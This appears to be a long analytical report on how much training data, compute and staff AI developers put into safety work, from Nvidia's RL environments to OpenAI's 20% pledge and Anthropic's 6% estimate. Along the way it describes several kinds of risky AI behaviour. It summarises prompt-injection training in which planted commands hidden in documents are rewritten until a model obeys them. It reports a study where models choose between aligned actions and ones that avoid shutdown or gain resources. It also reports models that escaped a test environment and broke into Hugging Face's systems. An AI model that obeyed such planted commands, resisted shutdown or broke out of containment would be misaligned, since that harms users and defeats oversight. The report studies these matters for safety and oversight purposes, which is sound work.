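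Nvidia has moved more safety work into RL with each model. It lists no safety tasks among those for Nemotron 3 Nano's main RL stage. It trained Super on 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader. These included two new ones for safety, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make the model harder to trick. The count doesn't show how much of the training data was about safety, because environments vary so much in size. Nano's ranged from 690 office tasks to 135,000 science questions.

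For Ultra, Nvidia also trained a specialist model to resist hidden instructions. In each task, a user makes an ordinary request, and a document the model must read contains a planted command, such as one to leak or change data. To make the attacks hard, Nvidia had one model keep rewriting the planted command until a second model obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. A program checks whether the model in training carried out the planted action. Few other parts of value training have such a clear test of success, and because the check is automatic, a developer can expand this sort of safety training as easily as RL on mathematics or code.

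### Training on written principles

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and base training on that document. The best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model revises its own answers to fit a set of principles, which then guide RL from AI feedback. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. Neither company publishes how much training data it derives from its document.

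Nemotron 3 Super is an open example of how a developer can turn a policy into training data. Nvidia used a policy, which could be short, to determine the content of 45,000 safety examples. It first used classifiers to assign each prompt a type of response, such as giving helpline details, refusing with a short explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. A model then wrote brief reasoning about what made the prompt sensitive, followed by a final answer consistent with that reasoning. Finally, Nvidia used a moderation classifier to remove unsafe answers.

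Written principles can influence training without producing any examples. Nvidia's reward model for Super takes principles as part of its input, and Nvidia used them to guide Super's behaviour on safety and on questions about its identity. In work on Ultra, Nvidia found that it could change the principles without retraining the reward model. A developer could therefore change the values it rewards by editing the principles, without changing the number of prompts or examples.

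Suppose a constitution is 30,000 tokens long. Training on it once adds almost nothing to the mix. If a grader model reads the whole document before judging each of 1.6 million answers, it reads 48 billion tokens. That is nearly three times the entire Olmo mix estimated above, but none of it counts as training data.

### Documents about good conduct in pretraining

Value data can also enter training before post-training. For example, Ettinger and colleagues included a sample of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, which contains safety prompts, in Olmo 3's midtraining. A more deliberate approach is to add documents that describe AI systems behaving well, so that the model learns to predict such behaviour from an AI.

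Tice and colleagues ran a controlled test of this idea. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. The baseline used ordinary data, and a second version used data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations acting well in one version and badly in the other. The documents imitated forms such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

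The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or otherwise protect its own goals. They had written the synthetic documents to match one group of scenarios and held back a second group to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
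|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit carried over to the held-back questions. The benefit also lasted after all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Adding the examples only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

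These results call for caution because picking the better of two described actions is easier than behaving well through a long task, and the model is tiny by 2026 standards. The post-training used Olmo 3's safety data, which focuses on misuse, so a company that already trains its models against deception and power-seeking in post-training might gain less from the documents. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, which complicates the idea that models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

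If the method holds up in larger models, a company could use it to do most of its value training during pretraining, and figures for post-training would not include that training. The added documents contained 5.5 billion tokens, more than the roughly 4 billion that the researchers used for all of their supervised fine-tuning. Training on 1% of pretraining tokens takes about 1% of pretraining compute, roughly 300 times the share in the earlier example of fine-tuning on good conduct.

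### What companies pay for data

AI companies also buy data from outside suppliers. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, reports that there are no good statistics on this spending. Investors and people in the business estimate it at more than $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies.

Much of this market developed by selling human work, such as rating answers and writing expert demonstrations. Scale AI, long one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Its competitor Surge reported $1.2 billion for the same year. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes both companies moving into task environments for RL. Building an environment can involve a lot of routine programming, such as copying a website for a model to practise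 on, and AI companies often prefer to pay others to do it.

Estimates of spending on environments differ widely. Shafaq News, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though Wing VC thinks Anthropic is the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use. Wing VC expected total spending by the AI companies to grow three to five times into 2026, but even that growth would turn $50 million into at most $250 million. Anthropic's leaders had only discussed the $1 billion, and that figure may cover more than the contracts Wing VC counted. If Wing VC's estimate is closer, environments were still a small part of spending on data when it was made.

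None of these figures separates value training from capability training. The environments on sale mostly cover skills such as software engineering, using a computer, mathematics, finance and law, which suggests that most of this money goes to capability. Human feedback is harder to classify, since it rewards both skill and conduct. Suppliers often can't tell how customers use their environments. When Epoch AI asked, one founder said it would be hard to tell how much was for RL and how much was for producing model answers to use in fine-tuning.

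## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20 percent?

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fixed share of its compute to one kind of safety research. This is the best-known numerical pledge of its kind, and people still disagree about how much compute OpenAI promised, to whom, and by when.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find ways to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intent. Sutskever and Leike expected RL from human feedback to fail once people could no longer judge a model's work. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, test whether they could trust it, and then run it on a great deal of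 compute.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. Right after introducing the team in the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would go to the problem of superintelligence alignment over the next four years, and it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. The opening reads like a budget for the team, while the later passage lets OpenAI use the compute elsewhere for work on the same problem.

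Leike allowed for both readings from the start. In Filan's podcast episode *24* (2023), he said the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more definite in an August 2023 interview with Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, where he said it was "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team with more engineering experience might then use most of the compute to scale it up. He also said that "secured" covered the compute OpenAI already had and everything it had on order.

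One of Wiblin's listeners pointed out that the pledge covered 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute, which could soon be a small part of the total because the company's compute was growing every year, and that investment in capabilities might grow much faster. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase.

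He had a point, since an experiment on a small model needs the same compute however much the rest of the company uses. But some of the work he had in mind would need more compute as models grew. One example was automated interpretability, which uses AI to work out what is happening inside a model. He hoped to run it across all of OpenAI's biggest model, and a fixed amount of compute allows fewer such runs with each larger model. Leike was confident that OpenAI would provide more compute if the team had a good plan for it.

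### Refused requests and the end of the team

The team did not get even the promised amount, about six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's were always far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra chip time, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests had been turned down, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

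The team still produced some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the boardroom dispute can't fully explain the shortage.

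Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes posts in which Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. It later closed other safety teams.

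Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's account, the approach they described emphasized testing models in development much more than finding theoretical ways to make far more powerful ones safe. The 2023 pledge was for research on systems that did not yet exist, so OpenAI was changing the kind of work it wanted to do as well as who did it.

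Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Others have since supported their account on the record. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, as reported by Tech Brew. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and others, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

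The age of the hardware matters because older chips do less work per hour. If the team had 1.5% of the company's chip-hours, on chips a third as fast as the rest, it would have had only about 0.5% of the computing operations. Tech Brew does not say which measure the 1% to 2% refers to, or whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of what it was using later. Even so, the evidence that the team got far less than 20% is strong, because Leike's posts, Saunders's testimony and the two investigations all support this conclusion.

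### OpenAI's reply to senators

In July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. Their summary of the pledge was looser than the original because it left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety.

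OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied at the end of the month that the company was keeping its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He described the pledge as at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used for AI safety over several years. He said OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company rather than for one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used toward the pledge so far.

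Altman repeated the point in a post reproduced by NDTV, but he wrote of 20% of "the computing resources" and didn't mention 2023. He introduced this with "as we said last july", although OpenAI's promise that July had been much smaller.

| Statement | 20% of what? | For what? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening (July 2023) | compute secured to date | "this effort", just after introducing the team | unclear |
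| OpenAI's announcement, later passage (July 2023) | compute secured to date | superintelligence alignment, by many teams | four years |
| Leike to Wiblin (August 2023) | compute in hand and on order | the same problem, not necessarily the one team | not stated |
| Kwon's letter (July 2024) | compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | several years |
| Altman's post (August 2024) | "the computing resources" | safety across the company | not stated |

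Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved all the compute for one team, as the later passage of the announcement and Leike's comments to Wiblin show. But he also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In 2023, OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse, disinformation and bias. Under Kwon's description, compute for that existing work could count towards the 20%, so OpenAI could keep the promise without devoting any more compute to safety.

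### How much compute was 20 percent?

The wording also left the amount unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate it. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Part of the confusion is that "compute" can mean either chips or the work they do. A company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years provides the same amount of computing every year. If it instead sets aside a fifth of one year's computing work, it provides that amount only once, spread over the four years however it likes.

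The difference is large when a company is growing fast. Suppose that OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year, that this was also the amount it had secured, and that its use then tripled every year. The tripling is an assumption chosen for illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's actual growth. Over four years the company would use

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

The table shows how many units each reading of the pledge would provide, with the share of that year's compute in brackets.

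| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in all, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 | 20% |

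The last reading implies 40 times as much compute as the first two. It does not fit the phrase "secured to date", but anyone who saw only Altman's post, or a headline about 20% of OpenAI's computing power, could easily have believed it.

The pledge would be a larger share of total compute if growth were slower. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the four-year total would be 1,500 units, so 20 units would be 1.3% of it and 80 units would be 5.3%. Chips on order would also raise the share. If they brought the secured amount to 200 units, the pledge would double, to 1% or 4% of the total in the tripling example.

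Whether the 1% to 2% that the team reportedly received fell short of the promise depends on how the promise is read. If that was its share of the first year's compute, the team had one or two units. If OpenAI owed it 20 units a year, the team got at most a tenth of what it was owed. But if OpenAI owed 20 units in total and could leave most of them until the end, one or two units in the first year would be on schedule.

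The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise. In the example, it could provide all 20 units in the final year with only 0.7% of that year's compute. This would satisfy the wording but do little to help solve the problem by mid-2027, as originally planned. Researchers who get most of their compute in the last year have little time to learn from one large experiment before designing the next.

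### What a checkable pledge would need

An outsider can check a pledge only if it names the total and sets a minimum for each period. A company could promise a percentage of its R&D compute every quarter, so the amount would grow with the company and couldn't all be left to the end. Or it could promise a fixed number of hours on a named type of chip, so it couldn't meet the target with its oldest hardware. OpenAI already budgeted by the quarter, so a quarterly minimum would have fit its existing process.

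The pledge also has to specify who receives the compute and who can refuse a request for it. The Superalignment team had been publicly promised compute but still had to ask executives for chips. If a company reports only how much compute a team used, low use could mean that executives refused requests or that the team had no experiments ready. A record of requests and refusals would distinguish the two.

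Whether a company has kept its promise can depend on what counts as safety work. OpenAI does not appear to have made another numerical pledge since 2023, although outsiders have proposed new ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would continue to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but it did not give a share. It did say that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour during training, testing and some other uses needs roughly 20% extra compute. That figure is a percentage of the inference compute being monitored, not of the company's total compute.

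Monitoring could count as a safety effort under Altman's description, although it is a safeguard rather than research on superintelligence alignment. In the tripling example, if OpenAI monitored inference that used 5% of its fourth-year compute, or 135 units, the monitoring would take another 27 units, more than the 20 units pledged. OpenAI could then meet its 2023 commitment through monitoring alone, without doing any research on the problem that the Superalignment team was set up to solve.

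Finally, someone outside the company needs access to the records. OpenAI can evidently track its compute closely. When it moved its Astra models into more secure environments in August 2026, it published how this changed its chip allocation. The allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while that to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Sorting compute by purpose is harder than sorting it by model, but the same job records would be a starting point.

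In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could also check a compute pledge if they could see how OpenAI allocates its chips and which requests for them it turns down.

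## How much research compute goes to safety today?

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. This figure covers compute already used, unlike OpenAI's 20%, which was a promise. Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September, along with measures of how much of its research is now done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents.

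The release came a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful in such an agreement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic discussed, as examples, reserving some compute for safety and limiting how much of it AI research agents can use.

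### What Anthropic counted

Some of Anthropic's R&D compute goes to work that can make a model both safer and more useful, such as finding a better way to get it to follow instructions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic did not count such work as safety research. Anthropic also left out a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, and it calls the 6% a conservative estimate for both reasons.

To see how much the treatment of mixed work could matter, divide R&D compute into three parts: S for work that serves only safety, M for mixed work, and C for work that serves only capability. Anthropic's figure is then

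S ÷ (S + M + C) ≈ 6%.

A company that counted mixed work as safety would instead report (S + M) ÷ (S + M + C). For the same week of research, the reported safety share would be 16% if mixed work took 10% of R&D compute, and 36% if it took 30%. These amounts are invented, but much ordinary post-training could plausibly count as mixed.

Anthropic's rule is more useful for outsiders, because a company has an interest in labeling borderline work as safety. Dean and Larsen recommend much the same rule for their proposed disclosures, counting work as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if it also helps safety. Otherwise, a company could label research as safety even if it made its models much more capable.

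Under this rule, Anthropic's RL stage would most naturally count as capability, because it teaches conduct and skill together. The 6% may therefore include very little of the training that shapes Claude's own behaviour. It is best read as a figure for safety research, and is not much help in estimating how much compute goes to value training.

It is less clear where Anthropic counted the compute for monitoring its own AI agents. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In Anthropic's analysis of more than a billion agent decisions from August, this system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Reading that much agent output takes compute, but IT之家's account of the exclusions mentions only the safety classifiers.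 The compute for agent monitoring could be in the 6%, in the excluded pool, or on the capability side as part of running agents.

Even a complete count of chips wouldn't measure effort, so safety could make up much more than 6% of Anthropic's research effort. But safety researchers could also be getting fewer chips than they asked for, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, and the 6% figure would be consistent with that too.

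### One week in July

Anthropic can move its compute quickly from one use to another. In its stock-market filing, the company calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between serving customers, running its own internal tools, building models and doing research (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It also reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so when it gives chips to safety research, some other use usually has to do without them.

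Safety's share of R&D compute, measured over one week, depends on what else the company was running. Suppose R&D used 100 units of compute, with 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. If the run finished and its chips went to customers, R&D would fall to 60 units, and the same 6 units of safety research would make up 10% of it. If the company doubled the size of the run instead, R&D would rise to 140 units and safety's share would fall to 4.3%.

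According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks in August 2026 on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller jobs to test its safeguards. If OpenAI had measured safety's share of R&D during those two weeks, the share could have been unusually high without any increase in safety research. It might also have barely changed, if the company used the freed chips for other capability work or counted idle chips in the total.

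Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If a company's R&D compute grows fourfold a year, it has to double its safety compute every six months to keep safety at 6% of the total. If it keeps safety compute constant, the share falls to 3% after six months and 1.5% after a year.

We can't tell from one measurement which of these paths Anthropic is on. The company will publish its new measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026). Even two or three more measurements would help a lot, especially if Anthropic gave the absolute amount of safety compute each time. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like these from inside the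 company.

### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, about 12%, but press reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of all R&D compute. IT之家 reported that safety used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, which would be twice safety's share of all R&D compute.

If EconoTimes is right, the 12% is AI-driven research's share of R&D compute, not safety's. Safety used 6%, and some of that compute may also be included in the 12%. If IT之家 is right, safety gets a larger share of compute in AI-driven research than elsewhere in the company.

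IT之家's version also sets a limit on how much research AI was driving. Let f be the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work. Safety's part of that work cannot be more than all of Anthropic's safety compute, so

12% × f ≤ 6%,

and f can be at most one half. If f were a quarter, AI-driven safety research would take 3 of every 100 units. The other 3 units of safety research would then be only 4% of the remaining 75.

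EconoTimes' reading is more likely. Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents use, and on this reading it published one figure relevant to each idea. A limit on the agents' share would make little sense to readers who didn't know that share.

The 12% is also compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26% of the company's R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervised. Anthropic based the 26% on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, so it measures a share of work rather than compute. AI could lead a quarter of the work while using an eighth of the compute. This evidence isn't proof, but it is reason enough not to quote 12% as a second estimate of safety's share.

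### Safety as a share of all compute

To turn the 6% into a share of everything Anthropic runs, a reader needs to know how much of the company's compute goes to R&D. Gan writes that "one frontier lab's 2026 accounts" put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. The lab is almost certainly Anthropic, since Gan's paper draws on the company's filing. If all of that 73% was R&D, safety's share of the whole was

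6% × 73% ≈ 4.4%.

Some of the 73% was probably not R&D. It may include compute for free users, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and idle chips, and excluding these would lower the estimate. But 73% is a minimum, and a higher figure would raise the estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the week in July was typical of the period in the accounts, and that a dollar buys the same amount of compute for every use. The second assumption could easily be wrong. IT之家 and EconoTimes do not say what the 6% measures, and it may be a share of chip-hours. If it is, and safety researchers worked mostly on older, cheaper chips, as OpenAI's reportedly did, their share of spending would be lower than 6%.

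The table shows how the answer changes with R&D's share of all compute, if safety is always 6% of R&D.

| R&D as a share of all compute | Where the R&D share comes from | Safety research as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | starting point of Gan's economic model | 3.3% |
| 68% | Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure | 4.1% |
| 73% | Gan's reading of the accounts, if all spending outside paying customers is R&D | 4.4% |
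| 85% | a higher value, chosen for illustration | 5.1% |

A reasonable estimate is therefore between 3% and 5% of all compute. The uncertainty about mixed work is larger than this range and could change the estimate severalfold.

Including the classifiers that Anthropic left out could also change the figure a lot. In their invented disclosure, Dean and Larsen give 64% of compute to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D, and 4% to safeguard classifiers. The other R&D uses 5.9% of all R&D compute, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. A company with those numbers could accurately report that safety received 6% of its R&D compute, 4% of its total compute, or, if it included the classifiers, 8% of its total compute. The example illustrates that safeguards could use as much compute as safety research, but it isn't evidence about any real company.

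Even a few percent of Anthropic's compute costs a lot of money. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. If spending continued at $6 billion a quarter in July, it came to about $460 million a week. At 4.4%, safety research would have used around $20 million of compute in the week that Anthropic measured. That is more than three times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek estimated for the official training run of DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because it combines reported spending with an estimated share, but it means that Anthropic could run some very large safety experiments with a small share of its compute.

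### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI reported about 20% extra compute for safety monitoring, which looks much larger than Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI had introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after two events that summer. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. On 7 August, the unreleased Astra model did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

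The 20% applies only to monitored work. If a monitored task takes 100 units of compute, monitoring it takes about 20 more. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the extra 20.

In that example, monitoring adds 20% to compute use but makes up 16.7% of the new total, or 20 of 120 units. Its share of the whole company's compute depends on how much work the system covers. The table shows this share for a company that used 100 units before it introduced monitoring.

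| Units of work monitored | Extra units for monitoring | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 16.7% |

The last row is unlikely to describe OpenAI, since the system is for the riskiest work. Either of the first two rows could, but Constantin does not report how much of the company's compute the system covers.

Even with that information, the 20% would not be comparable with Anthropic's 6%. Anthropic's figure covers safety research and excludes at least some of its safeguards, while OpenAI's covers a safeguard and excludes research. The companies also divided by different totals, R&D compute at Anthropic and monitored work at OpenAI. A company could match either figure while doing none of the work that the other measures.

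The two kinds of figure also change for different reasons. A monitor that used less compute but caught dangerous behaviour just as well would lower OpenAI's overhead, and that would be progress. Compute for safety research could also fall because researchers had found more efficient methods, but it could fall because the company had cut their projects.

Anthropic's checks on its own agents are the closest counterpart to OpenAI's system. IT之家 reports how many actions Anthropic checked and blocked, but not how much compute the checks used. A fair comparison would require Anthropic to publish the extra compute used for each unit of agent work it monitors, or OpenAI to publish the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety research.

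### Compute at other developers

Outside estimates for the other large American developers mostly cover total compute. Epoch AI estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had at the end of 2025, but doesn't divide the amounts between safety and capability. It gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

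The last column below applies the 4.4% estimate of Anthropic's share to all five companies' totals. For the other four, the result is a point of comparison, not an estimate of what they actually do.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 4.4% of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 75,000 |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | 44,000 or more |
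| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 26,000 to 31,000 |
| Google DeepMind | probably under 2 million | under 88,000 |
| Meta's frontier AI division | probably less than OpenAI | under 75,000 |

The amounts for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half went to DeepMind's research and models. If either company reported safety compute as a share of all its chips, the percentage would look small partly because many of those chips aren't used for frontier AI.

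Renting further complicates the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts the compute each developer uses for R&D and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. This is the better basis for calculating the share of compute that goes to safety, because counting xAI's compute by ownership and Anthropic's by use would count the Colossus 1 chips twice.

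Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the year it made its 20% pledge. A fifth of that would be 20,000, or about 1.2% of the company's estimated total two years later. OpenAI could devote several times that much compute to safety, and its share would still be smaller than Anthropic's appears to be.

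## How many people work on safety, and what do the companies publish?

Safety staff made up about 3.4% of the workforce at four leading AI companies in March 2026, according to the broadest recent count. Olson (2026) called it a "rough estimate" in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, lists roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The count leaves out Meta.

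The 11,000 includes all employees, such as salespeople and lawyers, so the 3.4% is not comparable with Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its R&D compute goes to safety.

### Who counts as safety staff?

Mentat points out that the count has no stated definition of a safety role. Alignment researchers try to make models behave well, red-teamers attack models to find weaknesses, trust-and-safety staff handle misuse by customers, and policy staff write rules and talk to governments. Security staff, who protect the company's own systems, are also borderline. A company with 50 alignment researchers and 300 people handling misuse could report 50 safety staff or 350.

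Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson used the same figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post that criticises the companies' staffing. About 4.4% of OpenAI's employees would then work on safety.

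Even Anthropic's total headcount is uncertain. Intelligibberish gives about 1,500 employees in March 2026, which was probably out of date. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows growth from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At a steady rate of growth, the company would have had about 3,100 by mid-March. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May, puts the number at around 3,000. Even if all 170 of the remaining safety staff worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 6% of 3,000 employees.

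None of these sources gives the number of research staff, so the share of researchers who work on safety is unknown. It is probably well above 3.4%, the safety staff's share of all employees. If 40% of the 11,000 employees did research, including all 373 safety staff, 8.5% of researchers would work on safety.

Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, counted only people working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and put the number at about 16 in August 2024, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work. The later figure of 200 must cover more kinds of work, because OpenAI's safety staff almost certainly did not grow twelvefold in the next 19 months.

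*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety research across the whole field in one version and 620 in another. It lists policy and advocacy organisations separately. A model from 2022 had predicted 484 for 2025. The field may have grown faster than expected, though a fuller list of organisations could explain part of the difference. The author estimated the numbers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly from their research agendas and publications, and accepted that these estimates could be too low.

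| Group | Date | Source of the count | Safety staff | Share of all staff | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026 | Olson | about 373 | 3.4% | not defined |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Mentat | about 200 | 4.4% | not defined |
| xAI | 2026 | Mentat | 2 or 3 | unknown | not defined |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | 2026 | subtraction from Olson's total | about 170 | unknown | not defined |
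| OpenAI | August 2024 | Kokotajlo | about 16 | unknown | long-term AGI risk |
| The whole field | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 604 or 620 | does not apply | technical research |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Mentat notes that the four companies in Olson's count got poor grades for existential safety, but a grade can't be converted into a number of safety staff.

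### Departures and closed teams

OpenAI lost many of its AGI safety researchers in 2024, the year it disbanded the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo, who left that April, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained in August. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated more on products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

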